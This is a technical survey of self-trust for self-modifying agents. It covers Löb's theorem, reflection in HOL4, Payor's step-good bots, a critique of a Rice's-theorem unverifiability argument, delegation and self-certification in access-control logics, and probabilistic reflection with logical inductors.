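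3. At step t, machine 1 only builds its successor, so that step is safe too. Together these are the κ steps starting at t.

Machine 1 can therefore approve machine 2. Reflection loses one step of safety, but machine 2's period starts one step later, which makes up for the loss. Machine 2 can approve machine 3 by the same argument.

From outside Tκ, the result is as good as s, because the theorem is true for every value of κ and so no forbidden write ever occurs. Tκ itself cannot derive this conclusion from the theorem, because κ stands for a single unspecified number that Tκ cannot even prove is positive. It is also unclear what κ would represent for a real agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present both this system and their guarded ladder as technical victories, not realistic designs.

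### Reflection in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a reflection principle in the theorem prover HOL4 (*Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, 2015). Harrison had already shown, for HOL Light, that a stronger version of the logic can prove the ordinary version sound. But soundness means that every provable sentence φ is true in the models of the logic, and to use φ, a prover needs φ itself, with its usual meaning.

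Their method assumes a large cardinal, a set so large that standard set theory cannot prove it exists, and uses it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. An algorithm then translates between the two levels and produces a theorem that φ means the same inside the model as outside, even when φ mentions user-defined types and constants. If φ is provable, it is true in the model by soundness, and φ itself then follows from the translation theorem. The large cardinal assumption serves as the extra axioms in T′, so the result does not conflict with Löb's theorem.

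Fallenstein and Kumar used an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the principle to model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that can replace themselves. The implementation raised problems that were not apparent from the theory. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types at once. Their next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL.

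### Payor's chocolate example

All these remedies change the theory. In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor keeps the theory and changes what a parent must prove about its successor. His example is the chocolate problem from the first section, which he adapted from a puzzle by the LessWrong user cousin_it.

#### Safety over whole chains

A bot is chain-good if every bot takes the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each bot accepts the next. Equivalently, a bot is chain-good exactly when it takes the chocolate and accepts only chain-good successors. The definition uses chains because this shorter condition refers to itself without a box, so the diagonal lemma does not apply to it.

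Let ChainBot take the chocolate and accept another bot, Y, as its successor exactly when T proves that Y is chain-good. If T is sound, ChainBot is chain-good, because every successor it accepts really is. But T cannot prove this:

1. ChainBot is chain-good if and only if, for every bot Y, □(Y is chain-good) → Y is chain-good.
2. Let Y be a bot that refuses the chocolate. T proves that Y is not chain-good, so for this Y the condition becomes □⊥ → ⊥.
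3. If T proved ChainBot chain-good, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

A consistent T does not prove ChainBot chain-good, so ChainBot rejects a copy of itself.

#### Safety one step at a time

Payor instead requires only that proofs of safety will exist when they are needed. A bot is step-good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably step-good. This definition refers to itself only inside the provability operator, so the diagonal lemma allows it. StepBot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is step-good.

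1. StepBot is step-good if and only if it takes the chocolate and, for every bot Y, □(Y is step-good) → □(Y is step-good).
2. StepBot takes the chocolate, and the second condition is trivial. So T proves that StepBot is step-good.
3. StepBot therefore accepts a copy of itself.

StepBot accepts a successor if and only if there is a proof. The "only if" direction makes StepBot step-good, and the "if" direction makes it accept the copy. Payor credits the idea to a 2012 comment by a user called Giles.

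#### How soundness links the two definitions

If T is sound, every step-good bot is chain-good. The first bot in a chain takes the chocolate, and the second is provably step-good. The second is therefore step-good, by soundness, so it takes the chocolate and the third is provably step-good. Repeating this argument covers any finite chain, with one use of soundness for each link.

Consistency alone is not enough. Suppose StepBot reasons in U, a consistent but unsound theory that proves □φ for every φ. U therefore proves that every bot's successors are provably step-good, and so that any bot that takes the chocolate is step-good. StepBot would then accept a bot that takes the chocolate but accepts every successor, including one that refuses the chocolate.

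In the other direction, T proves the statement K that every provably chain-good bot is also provably step-good. Payor sketches a proof using Löb's theorem. Suppose □K.

1. If X is provably chain-good, then by the third principle T also proves that X is provably chain-good.
2. Inside T, suppose X accepts Y. T can confirm the acceptance by tracing X's run, so Y is provably chain-good too.
3. Since □K holds, T can use K, which makes Y provably step-good.
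4. So T proves that X takes the chocolate and that all its successors are provably step-good, which means that X is provably step-good.

This establishes ⊢ □K → K, so Löb's theorem gives ⊢ K. StepBot therefore accepts every successor that ChainBot would accept. It also accepts ChainBot itself, since K shows that ChainBot's successors are provably step-good.

#### A safe bot that StepBot rejects

Consider a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that T proves that Y is step-good. If T is sound, this bot is as safe as StepBot. To accept it, StepBot would have to prove that, for every Y, □□(Y is step-good) implies □(Y is step-good). When Y refuses the chocolate, this becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. A sound T does not prove this, by Löb's theorem, so StepBot rejects the bot.

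Payor takes this as a sign that the method does not give a bot general trust in its theory. The method works because the extra box in the definition matches a proof search that the successor carries out anyway. He considers allowing any number of nested boxes, but expects this to have difficulties too. Löb's theorem creates one. Let D be "for some k, putting k boxes in front of φ gives a true sentence". To approve a copy that acts on proofs of D, a bot would need to prove □D → D. By the theorem, it could then prove D for every φ, including ⊥, which a sound theory cannot do.

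#### Is there only one definition of step-good?

A commenter objected that self-referring definitions like this usually have infinitely many solutions, so a bot might trust exact copies of itself but not variants built with a different solution. Payor replied that the self-reference occurs only inside a box, and the commenter withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent.

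To see why, take two versions of step-good, and let E be the statement that they agree on every bot. If □E holds, T proves a successor good in one sense exactly when T proves it good in the other. The two definitions then impose the same condition on every bot, so E holds. This gives ⊢ □E → E, and therefore ⊢ E.

#### The same trick with a backup

Payor's method depends on the goal being a safety goal. Suppose a storage machine counts as good if it runs the backup or builds a successor that is provably good. A machine that only ever builds a copy of itself is then good if and only if it is provably good, so the statement "this machine is good" is a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves the statement, and the machine gets approval although no copy ever runs the backup.

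This happens even if T is sound, because a chain of bots that never runs the backup doesn't fail at any particular link. By contrast, a chain that stops taking chocolate fails at a particular link, which we can reach by using soundness finitely many times.

### An argument from Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that self-modification rules out proof altogether. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, relies on Rice's theorem, which states that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

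The paper represents self-modification as a computable operation Φ that turns any program x into its next version, Φ(x). If two programs compute the same function, their next versions must also compute the same function. Φ must make at least one safe program unsafe. A program that never gives any output counts as unsafe, and Φ must keep it unsafe. No algorithm can then decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether Φ preserves a program's safety status depends only on the function the program computes, and Φ preserves it for some programs but not others.

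Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this theorem that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

That conclusion does not follow, as an example in the paper shows. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ restricts each program to answering at most the input 0, which makes every safe program unsafe. So if a program is known to be safe, an algorithm that always predicts "the next version will be unsafe" is always right.

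The theorem also does not apply to an agent that changes itself only after finding a proof. Let Φ search proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that a proposed new program is safe. If it finds one, it returns the new program; otherwise it keeps the old one. If T is sound, Φ never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so it does not meet the theorem's conditions. The program can still change its behavior many times. Milawa is a working example. Its kernel requires a fidelity proof before every switch to a new checker, and each new checker accepts proofs that the previous one rejects.

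Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ or the safety property can avoid the result, and treats such restrictions, including proof-carrying code, as sacrifices of generality. Requiring a proof is a restriction, but it does not force the system to stop changing, which the claimed choice between safety and generality requires.

The paper also argues that a second system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. To judge a general system, the supervisor would have to be just as general, and so would need a supervisor of its own. This argument overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. A small, fixed checker can verify a proof about a program much more capable than itself. Another of the paper's theorems shows that if a verifier observes behaviour on only finitely many inputs, and passes every program that looks correct on them, a program can pass and still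 misbehave on other inputs. The theorem does not apply to a proof checker, because a proof of s covers every step.

An agent that acts on proofs faces the difficulty at line 3 of the first argument in this section. If "safe" covers everything the new program might later build, the agent needs reflection or one of the workarounds for lacking it. This limit comes from Löb's theorem and applies even when every program in the chain is safe.

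Because of undecidability, such an agent will refuse some safe programs however long it searches, provided T is sound. An algorithm can list all of T's theorems, but no algorithm can list every program that never makes a forbidden write, so some safe programs have no proof of safety in T.

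## Self-granted authority in access-control logic

In the previous sections, a machine relies on another only after proving something about the other's program. Computer systems usually decide whom to trust by policy instead. An administrator specifies whose statements to accept for which requests, and nobody has to prove that those statements are reliable. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) turned such policies into a logic, and computer security researchers have since produced many variants.

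A principal is any source of requests, such as a person, a program or a machine. The formula "P says φ" means that principal P has stated or requested φ. To decide a request, a component called the reference monitor first establishes who made it, for example by checking a digital signature. This gives the monitor a formula such as "P says φ", and it then tries to derive φ from that formula and the policy. Most access-control logics give "P says" the two properties of the modal logic K, necessitation and distribution, so each principal has its own box.

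"P controls φ" abbreviates (P says φ) → φ, which is reflection for φ with "P says" in place of □. The storage prover's goal was to prove reflection for every φ, whereas an administrator grants it without proof for chosen sentences. Garg (2009), in *Principal-Centric Reasoning in Constructive Authorization Logic*, gives the example of an online library that accepts a university's word on who its members are and lets members download articles. The university's word alone does not establish other claims, because (P says φ) → φ is not a theorem of Garg's logic.

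Granting P control of every sentence would be unsafe, because the sentences include ⊥. If P made a single contradictory statement, the monitor's premises would become contradictory, and the monitor could then derive any request from anyone.

### Delegation and the hand-off axiom

"A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too. Every principal speaks for itself, and if A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C. The hand-off axiom lets a principal appoint its own representatives:

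(B says (A speaks for B)) → (A speaks for B).

In other words, B controls "A speaks for B".

Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* works through a two-principal version of the following example. A file's owner O uses a storage program P, which relies on a backup service B. Let d be "the old copy of the file may be deleted". Line 1 is the policy, and lines 2 to 4 are signed statements that have reached the monitor.

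| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O controls d | policy |
| 2 | O says (P speaks for O) | signed by O |
| 3 | P says (B speaks for P) | signed by P |
| 4 | B says d | signed by B |
| 5 | P speaks for O | hand-off, from 2 |
| 6 | B speaks for P | hand-off, from 3 |
| 7 | P says d | from 4 and 6 |
| 8 | O says d | from 5 and 7 |
| 9 | d | from 1 and 8 |

If B also asks to delete someone else's archive, the same steps show that O says to delete it too. The monitor still refuses, because O does not control the archive.

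Delegation does not give the owner O the program P's own authority. Suppose P controls k, "the cache may be cleared", and O does not. If O says k, k does not follow, because P speaks for O but O does not speak for P. The relation has a direction because, in the classical possible-worlds semantics described in *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (Hirsch and Clarkson, 2013), P speaks for O when P sees every world that O sees. Suppose O sees only world a, P sees both a and b, and k is true only at a. Then O says everything P says, but O also says k, which P does not say because k is false at b.

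Who makes the appointment also matters, because the hand-off axiom does not apply if B says (B speaks for P). Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2009) warn in *Permission to Speak* against putting a bare line such as (B says d) → (O says d) into the policy, because B itself could have added it. They therefore let each principal add only statements that carry its own name.

Full speaking-for is a large grant, since it covers everything O controls. A more general hand-off axiom allows narrower ones:

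(O says (φ → (O says ψ))) → (φ → (O says ψ)).

If φ is "B says d" and ψ is d, O can accept B's word on d and nothing else. Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that uses mobile phones in place of keys, offers both kinds of delegation. In Abadi's illustration, Jon's phone cannot prove that Jon may open a door, so it sends a request for help to Mike's phone. Mike can let Jon speak for him in one of his roles, or delegate only the authority to open that door.

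### A policy that lets P certify itself

Let x be "P may write directly to the disk". Suppose the administrator decides that P may do so if P says that it controls this permission. The policy is

Q = (P says (P controls x)) → x.

The following derivation uses only K.

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (P controls x) | ordinary logic |
| 2 | (P says x) → (P says (P controls x)) | necessitation and distribution, from 1 |
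| 3 | Q → (P controls x) | ordinary logic, from 2 |
| 4 | (P says Q) → (P says (P controls x)) | necessitation and distribution, from 3 |
| 5 | (Q ∧ (P says Q)) → x | ordinary logic, from 4 |

Line 3 shows that the policy gives P ordinary control of x, so P can get the permission by asking for it. Line 5 shows that P also gets the permission merely by repeating the policy, even if it never says x or claims to control x. This could happen by accident, since a program that signs a copy of its access policy and forwards it to another machine has said Q.

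Q has the form of the premise of Payor's Lemma, with "P says" as the box. The lemma requires Q to be a theorem, and necessitation then gives "P says Q". A policy is only an assumption, so necessitation does not apply and P has to say Q itself. Otherwise, x does not follow from Q. For a counterexample, take two worlds, a and b, where P sees only b from a and nothing from b, and let x be false at both. At a, Q is true and x is false, but P does not say Q.

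Plain control is safer than Q, because a principal can claim authority without exercising it. In the one-world model that separated Löb's premise from Payor's, P controls x and says that it does, but x is still false.

The administrator could instead require a certificate from the owner, with the policy (O says (P controls x)) → x. The derivation then fails, even if O also says the policy. A counterexample is a model with a single world where x is false, O sees that world, and P sees none. The policy is true there and O says it, but O does not say that P controls x. The certificate requirement no longer protects x if O has let P speak for O, because P can then issue the owner's certificate.

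### Statements that nobody made

Line 4 assumes that P's statements are closed under logical consequence. P has signed Q, so the monitor attributes to P everything that follows from Q. Hirsch and Clarkson call this condition Worldview Closure and say it has been standard since the first authorization logics. The 1993 calculus assumes it, as do the logics of Garg and of Dinesh and colleagues. Abadi mentions a 2001 alternative by Joseph Halpern and Ron van der Meyden that gives "says" no special rules. In such a system, repeating Q does not help P, who has to make the required claim explicitly.

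Some logics attribute even more to P. A common axiom called Unit, φ → (P says φ), makes every principal affirm every truth. Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, accept it because they take "says" to express what a principal is prepared to affirm, not what it knows. Under Unit, the policy Q implies "P says Q", and so by line 5 it implies x. The administrator who writes Q therefore grants the permission outright, even if P makes no statement of its own.

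Garg's 2009 logic gives the same result without Unit. It has the axiom P says ((P says φ) → φ), meaning that every principal says its own statements are true. Garg calls such principals conceited. The axiom makes "P says (P controls x)" a theorem, so Q again reduces to x.

Garg and Pfenning give administrators a way to check whether a principal can influence a decision. If neither the policy nor the request mentions a principal, and the policy has no premises about all principals, then nothing that principal says can affect whether the monitor derives the request. This check does not help with Q, which mentions P.

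### How a false statement can escalate

Abadi, who surveyed the field in *Logic in Access Control* (2003), found that Unit behaves badly in classical logic. It implies

(A says φ) → (φ ∨ (A says ⊥)).

The proof has two cases. If φ is true, the conclusion holds. If φ is false, Unit gives "A says ¬φ", which combines with "A says φ" to give "A says ⊥". A principal that says ⊥ says everything, so one false statement by A amounts to a request for everything that A controls.

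It might seem that a dishonest principal gains little from this, because it could have made those requests anyway. Delegation makes the problem more serious. Let c be "the new copy is complete". The owner controls d, permission to delete the old copy, and accepts the backup service's word on c alone. Now suppose B says c when c is false:

1. By the delegation, O says c.
2. By Unit, O says ¬c, so O says ⊥ and therefore d.
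3. O controls d, so the monitor derives d.

B had authority only to report on the new copy, but its false report allows the old copy to be deleted when the new one is incomplete.

The general hand-off axiom has a similar effect without Unit. Dinesh and colleagues cite Abadi's result that the axiom makes (B says φ) → (¬φ → (B says ψ)) provable for every ψ. If B says φ, then B also says ¬φ → (B says ψ), because φ implies this conditional. The axiom then makes the conditional true.

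Most later work avoids the problem by using constructive logic, where a proof of "φ or ψ" must establish one of the two. Garg and Pfenning note that a proof of "A says φ" does not generally provide a proof of φ or a proof that A says something else, so the first formula fails. Abadi reports that a constructive logic based on the Dependency Core Calculus, originally a tool for program analysis, has Unit and hand-off as theorems, "apparently without annoying consequences".

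Switching to constructive logic only partly fixes the problem. The formula with ¬φ remains provable, because its derivation never uses the classical principle that φ is either true or false. In the backup example, a constructive monitor cannot derive "c or d" from B's report alone, but it still derives d once it has a proof of ¬c. Garg and Pfenning recommend leaving ⊥, and hence negation, out of policies, because a monitor might wrongly conclude ¬φ after failing to find φ on some remote machine. Without negation in the policy, the monitor also has no ¬c to start the escalation.

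Dinesh and colleagues keep classical logic and replace the hand-off axiom. A must say that B is permitted to say φ, and the new axiom then counts B's statement of φ as A's. Permission is a separate operator, so A no longer grants it by saying some arbitrary conditional. They also prove that the resulting logic is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a request follows.

### Worldviews and accountable claims

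Hirsch and Clarkson give each principal a worldview, the set of formulas it believes. "P says φ" is true when φ is in P's worldview, and P speaks for O when O's worldview includes P's and continues to do so as more facts become known. Their hand-off condition requires this inclusion to hold whenever O believes that P speaks for O. They used the proof assistant Coq to check that their proof rules are sound for this semantics, in about 2,400 lines of code.

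The logic leaves out Unit, so facts outside a worldview do not enter it automatically. In the backup example, O may believe c when c is false without thereby believing ⊥. A principal that does believe ⊥ counts as compromised, and every other principal then speaks for it. Self-certification still requires P to repeat Q, because the logic has necessitation and distribution but neither Unit nor Garg's axiom about conceited principals. The logic also has (P says φ) → (P says (P says φ)). With this principle, if P says Q, then P also says x, because P says that it controls x and therefore says that it says so, and x follows from this by Q.

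Voorneveld and Laud (2026), in *Modal Logic for Distributed Trust*, reject Unit for a different reason. They want to hold agents accountable for their claims, and Unit would attribute claims to an agent that it never made. They keep closure under logic, since an agent that makes a claim should also be accountable for its consequences. Their logic separates what an agent believes from what one agent claims to another, and it has no "speaks for".

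In this logic, trust has the form of control but holds within the recipient's beliefs. Agent a trusts agent b about φ when a believes that if b claims φ to a, then φ is true. The self-certification argument also works here, but only within the recipient's beliefs. If a believes Q and b claims Q to a, then a is aware of the claim and can derive x within its own beliefs, though other agents need not conclude x.

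Chains of trust remain vulnerable because, if each agent trusts the previous one about φ, any agent in the chain can start claiming φ and every later agent will accept the claim. Voorneveld and Laud suggest accepting only certain kinds of evidence for φ, asking several sources, or letting every agent consult one trusted authority. Their motivating example is the certificate authorities that vouch for cryptographic keys on the internet. These authorities can appoint further authorities, and several past incidents happened because one had appointed an organisation that should not have had the role.

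### When the principal is a prover

Löb's theorem does not automatically apply to "says". Its proof uses the third principle of □, which some of these logics have, and a self-referring sentence from the diagonal lemma, which none of them can construct. An administrator can therefore adopt "P controls x" without the monitor deriving x. Garg's logic depends on Löb's theorem not applying, because Löb's axiom would make its conceited principals say everything, just as it would make agents in KD45 believe everything.

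The theorem applies again if "P says φ" means that P has a proof of φ in T. Suppose the administrator also adds the policy to T's axioms, and the box refers to provability in the enlarged theory. "P controls x" then works like the earlier self-reflection axiom for s, and the enlarged theory proves x. The policy Q has the same result, since P says Q by necessitation.

The administrator can avoid this by giving the policy only to the monitor and letting P sign only what it proves in T without the policy. Q is then much less dangerous, because by Löb's theorem P can sign "P controls x", or Q itself, only if T proves x.

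## Self-trust with probabilities instead of proofs

A storage machine that cannot prove its backup service is reliable may still assign a 95% probability to its being reliable. Let P(φ) be the probability the machine assigns to the sentence φ, and let □φ now mean that P(φ) > p for a fixed threshold p, such as 0.9. We can then read □φ as "the machine believes φ".

Löb's theorem fails for this box. Let x be "the backup service never loses a file", and let □x be the sentence "the machine believes x". Suppose the machine gives x a probability of 0.05 and □x a probability of 0.01. The conditional □x → x is false only if □x is true and x is false, which has a probability of at most 0.01. So the machine gives □x → x a probability of at least 0.99, and therefore believes it. By Löb's axiom, □(□x → x) → □x, it would also have to believe x, but it gives x a probability of only 0.05.

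Löb's proof fails because distribution fails. If P(φ) and P(φ → ψ) are both just above 0.9, P(ψ) can be as low as about 0.8. Line 4 of the proof combines a belief in □L → φ with a belief in □L, so it supports φ only at about 0.8, but the assumption □φ → φ applies only above 0.9. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that using distribution typically weakens the belief in this way.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that probabilistic reasoning avoids the Löbian obstacle. For example, a theory can have the axiom P(⊥) = 0. It then proves ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, without proving ⊥, so the machine can assert that it does not believe a contradiction. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the assertion is about the machine's probabilities and not about which proofs exist in T.

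However, cooperation proofs based on Löb's theorem no longer work. Suppose two FairBots share the same probabilities, and each cooperates exactly when it believes that the other does. Then f ↔ □o and o ↔ □f, where f means that the first bot cooperates and o means that the second does. When □ meant provability, Löb's theorem guaranteed that both would cooperate. With □ as belief, P(f) = P(o) = 1 satisfies both conditions, but so does P(f) = P(o) = 0, where each bot expects the other to defect and both do.

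### A probability that describes itself

To reason about its own beliefs, the machine needs a symbol for P in its language. The diagonal lemma then produces sentences that refer to their own probability. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) how accurate such a machine's beliefs about its own probabilities can be.

They start from a consistent theory T that has no axioms about P, and require P to be coherent. This means that P gives probability 1 to T's axioms and to tautologies, gives 0 to contradictions, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). Their reflection principle then states that, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

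if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If P(s) is 0.93, for example, the machine is certain that P(s) lies between 0.92 and 0.94, and also between 0.9299 and 0.9301. The principle doesn't require the machine to be certain that P(s) is exactly 0.93.

A probabilistic version of the liar sentence shows why the intervals must exclude their endpoints. Let λ be a sentence with ⊢ λ ↔ P(λ) < 0.9.

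- If P(λ) were below 0.9, the machine would be certain of this, and so P(λ) would be 1.
- If P(λ) were above 0.9, the machine would be certain of that, and so P(λ) would be 0.
- So P(λ) is exactly 0.9. If the principle also covered closed intervals, the machine would be certain that P(λ) = 0.9. It would then be certain that λ is false, and P(λ) would be 0.

With open intervals, the last case causes no contradiction. For every positive fraction it can name, the machine assigns probability 1 to P(λ) being within that fraction of 0.9. It also assigns probability 0.9 to P(λ) being slightly below 0.9.

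To prove that some P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once, Christiano and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem:

1. Take any coherent P and collect all the true statements of the form a < P(φ) < b. Let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything in this collection.
2. F(P) is not empty. If we interpret the symbol P as the actual P, the whole collection is true, so the assignment that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one belongs to F(P).
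3. An average of two members of F(P) is also a member.
4. F behaves well in the limit. Suppose the assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, and members of F(P₁), F(P₂), … approach some P′. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onwards, so P′ gives this statement probability 1 as well. Hence P′ belongs to F(P).
5. By Kakutani's theorem, some P belongs to its own F(P), and this P satisfies the reflection principle.

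The proof uses open intervals in step 4. If P(φ) were exactly b, the values Pₙ(φ) could all lie above b, so a statement that P(φ) is at most b could be true of P but false of every Pₙ.

The argument shows only that such a P exists, and no program can compute it. But an agent with such a P trusts itself about almost every sentence. If P(φ) is below the threshold p, the agent is certain that it does not believe φ, so it is certain of □φ → φ. If P(φ) is above p, then □φ → φ is at least as likely as φ, so its probability is also above p. Only a sentence exactly at the threshold, such as λ when p is 0.9, can be an exception. Trust in every belief led to a contradiction for a belief predicate with necessitation and distribution, but that argument does not apply here because distribution fails.

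This kind of trust is cheap, however. The agent trusts itself about an unlikely sentence only because it knows that it doesn't believe it.

### Payor's Lemma with probabilities

Payor's Lemma uses distribution only to get from ⊢ x → (□x → x) to ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Abram Demski showed that two simple rules for probability are enough for this:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ P(φ) = 1.
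- If ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).

Since p is less than 1, the rule for theorems gives necessitation. The rule for implications gives what Demski calls weak distribution: if ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ □φ → □ψ. Weak distribution requires T to prove the implication, whereas ordinary distribution applies even when the agent only believes it. Using weak distribution at that one step leaves the rest of the earlier proof unchanged, so the premise ⊢ □(□x → x) → x still gives ⊢ x.

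Demski did not know whether the rules were consistent with other axioms that a sensible probability should satisfy. On their own, they allow an agent to give probability 1 to everything, including contradictions. The natural fix is to add P(⊥) = 0, but self-referring sentences could then, in principle, lead to a contradiction.

The stages used earlier to show that a belief predicate is consistent also work here. At each stage, a sentence has probability 1 if it was true at the previous stage, and 0 otherwise. Everything that follows from the two rules and P(⊥) = 0 is then true from some stage onwards, so no contradiction follows. No reasonable agent has beliefs like these, but the beliefs don't have to be reasonable to show that the rules are consistent.

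#### Kumar's derivation

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to derive Demski's rules for the P of Christiano and colleagues. The derivation treats "T proves φ" and "P(φ) = 1" as interchangeable, but a commenter pointed out that they are not. Let L be a sentence with ⊢ L ↔ P(L) < 1. If P(L) were less than 1, then by reflection the statement "P(L) < 1" would have probability 1, and so would L, which is a contradiction. So P(L) = 1, which makes L false, and T does not prove it.

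We can repair most of the derivation by replacing "T proves" with "has probability 1". Necessitation then follows from reflection, because if P(φ) = 1, the machine is certain that P(φ) exceeds p. For weak distribution, suppose P(φ → ψ) = 1, which implies P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). If P(ψ) is above p, the machine is certain that it believes ψ. If P(φ) is below p, it is certain that it does not believe φ. In both cases it is certain of □φ → □ψ. Kumar's proof uses the second argument whenever P(φ) is at most p, but if P(φ) and P(ψ) both equal p, reflection does not determine whether the machine is certain of □φ → □ψ.

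To close this gap, we can also require P to give probability 1 to "P(φ) ≤ P(ψ)" whenever T proves φ → ψ. These statements are true for every coherent P, so the fixed-point argument still works. Weak distribution then holds for the tautology x → (□x → x), the only case where the lemma needs it. So if P(□(□x → x) → x) = 1, then P(x) = 1. This makes P certain of x, but L shows that a machine can be certain of something false.

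#### Cooperation without caution

Kumar applied the lemma to groups. Let E be "everyone cooperates". Each agent cooperates if its probability for □E → E exceeds its own threshold, where □ uses the highest threshold in the group. By the lemma, all the agents then cooperate.

A commenter extended this to agents that only probably cooperate when their condition holds. If three agents each cooperate with a probability above 0.9, all three cooperate with a probability above 0.7. A version of the lemma still applies, with 0.7 as the group's threshold, but it shows only that the probability of E exceeds 0.7. Whether the agents cooperate therefore depends on how good their estimates are.

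The rule can lead machines to cooperate with a defector, although Kumar describes it as a formal version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". Suppose one machine in the group always defects, and T proves this from its program. Then P(E) = 0, and by reflection the others are certain of ¬□E. Like the agent that used PA+1 in a group with a defector, they therefore accept □E → E, and they all cooperate with the defector.

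When □ meant provability in a theory T shared by all the agents, the two-way version of this rule was cautious because a consistent T never proves that a sentence has no proof. This reason for caution disappears if a machine knows which sentences it does not believe. It also disappears under Demski's rules once P(⊥) = 0 is an axiom. If ⊢ ¬E, then ⊢ P(E) ≤ P(⊥), so ⊢ ¬□E, and the other machines again cooperate.

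Payor's Lemma therefore has a probabilistic version, but that version does not by itself make cooperation safe. Requiring a belief in E itself would restore caution but also bring back the outcome where everyone expects defection. In a later note at the top of the post, Kumar called its framing "somewhat confused" and asked readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

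### Logical inductors

Christiano and colleagues describe the probabilities of an ideal agent that already knows every logical consequence of its theory. A real machine has to assign probabilities to sentences before it has worked out whether they are true. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory for this in 2016, called logical induction. LessWrong's *Logical Induction* explains that the theory defines rationality by analogy with a prediction market, where good beliefs are computationally hard to win bets against.

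Let Pₙ(φ) be the price on day n of a share that pays 1 if φ is true. Traders are programs that choose their trades in polynomial time, and a theorem prover gradually settles some of the bets. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that computes such prices, but it is far too slow to use in practice.

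Their self-trust theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, that a program can generate efficiently. For each n, let f(n) be a later day and pₙ a probability. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)).

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is a softened test of whether the later price exceeds pₙ. It is 0 for prices up to pₙ, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ, and stays at 1 for higher prices. The sign ≳ means the left side may fall below the right side only by amounts that shrink to 0 as n grows.

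If the inductor sees a real chance that its later probability for φₙ will be clearly above pₙ, we can divide both sides by the expectation on the right. The result is that, conditional on later giving φₙ a probability above pₙ, the inductor already gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ. For example, a storage machine may not know today what it will conclude about a program after studying it for a month. But if it learned today that its later self would be more than 95% sure the program is harmless, it would already be at least about 95% sure.

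This holds because a trader could exploit any lasting failure. Suppose the left side were smaller than the right by 0.1 on infinitely many days. On those days, the trader buys a contract that pays 1 if φₙ is true and the later price exceeds pₙ. It also sells pₙ units of a contract that pays 1 if the later price exceeds pₙ, and keeps the 0.1 difference. If the later price stays at or below pₙ, neither contract pays. If the later price exceeds pₙ, the trader owes pₙ but can sell its share in φₙ for more than that.

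The test has to be soft for the same reason that Christiano's intervals have to be open. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is at most 0.9". If the later price exceeds 0.9, φₙ is false, so a sharp version of the theorem would require the inductor to give a high probability to a sentence that is false whenever the condition holds. The later price gets ever closer to 0.9, and the soft test's value is almost 0 when the price is only slightly above 0.9.

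The theorem does not prove □φ → φ for any sentence, and it guarantees nothing on any particular day. An inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary.

### From trusted beliefs to trusted actions

To approve a successor, a machine must judge what the successor will do as well as what it will believe. A logical inductor can extend its self-trust to actions in one restricted setting. Suppose its utility is a known computable function of its sequence of actions, and each day it chooses the action with the higher expected utility. Suppose also that it comes to expect as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will choose, even if another algorithm has made the previous k choices. Then, in the limit, it has no reason to let any fixed efficient algorithm make its next k choices.

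This falls short of approving a successor because the argument requires the inductor to work out the other algorithm's actions in advance. It therefore does not cover a successor whose choices are too hard to predict, which is the case that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires a parent to handle.

The number of steps k must also stay fixed. The errors at each step shrink to 0, but a growing chain of successors keeps adding steps whose errors have not yet shrunk. The machine can therefore end up trusting itself over any fixed number of steps without trusting an endless chain.

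Learning is another difficulty, because an agent gets feedback only on actions it takes. If it has never rewritten its own program, nothing corrects a wrong estimate of the result. Estimating utility by conditioning on an unlikely action makes the problem worse, because dividing by a small probability magnifies small errors.

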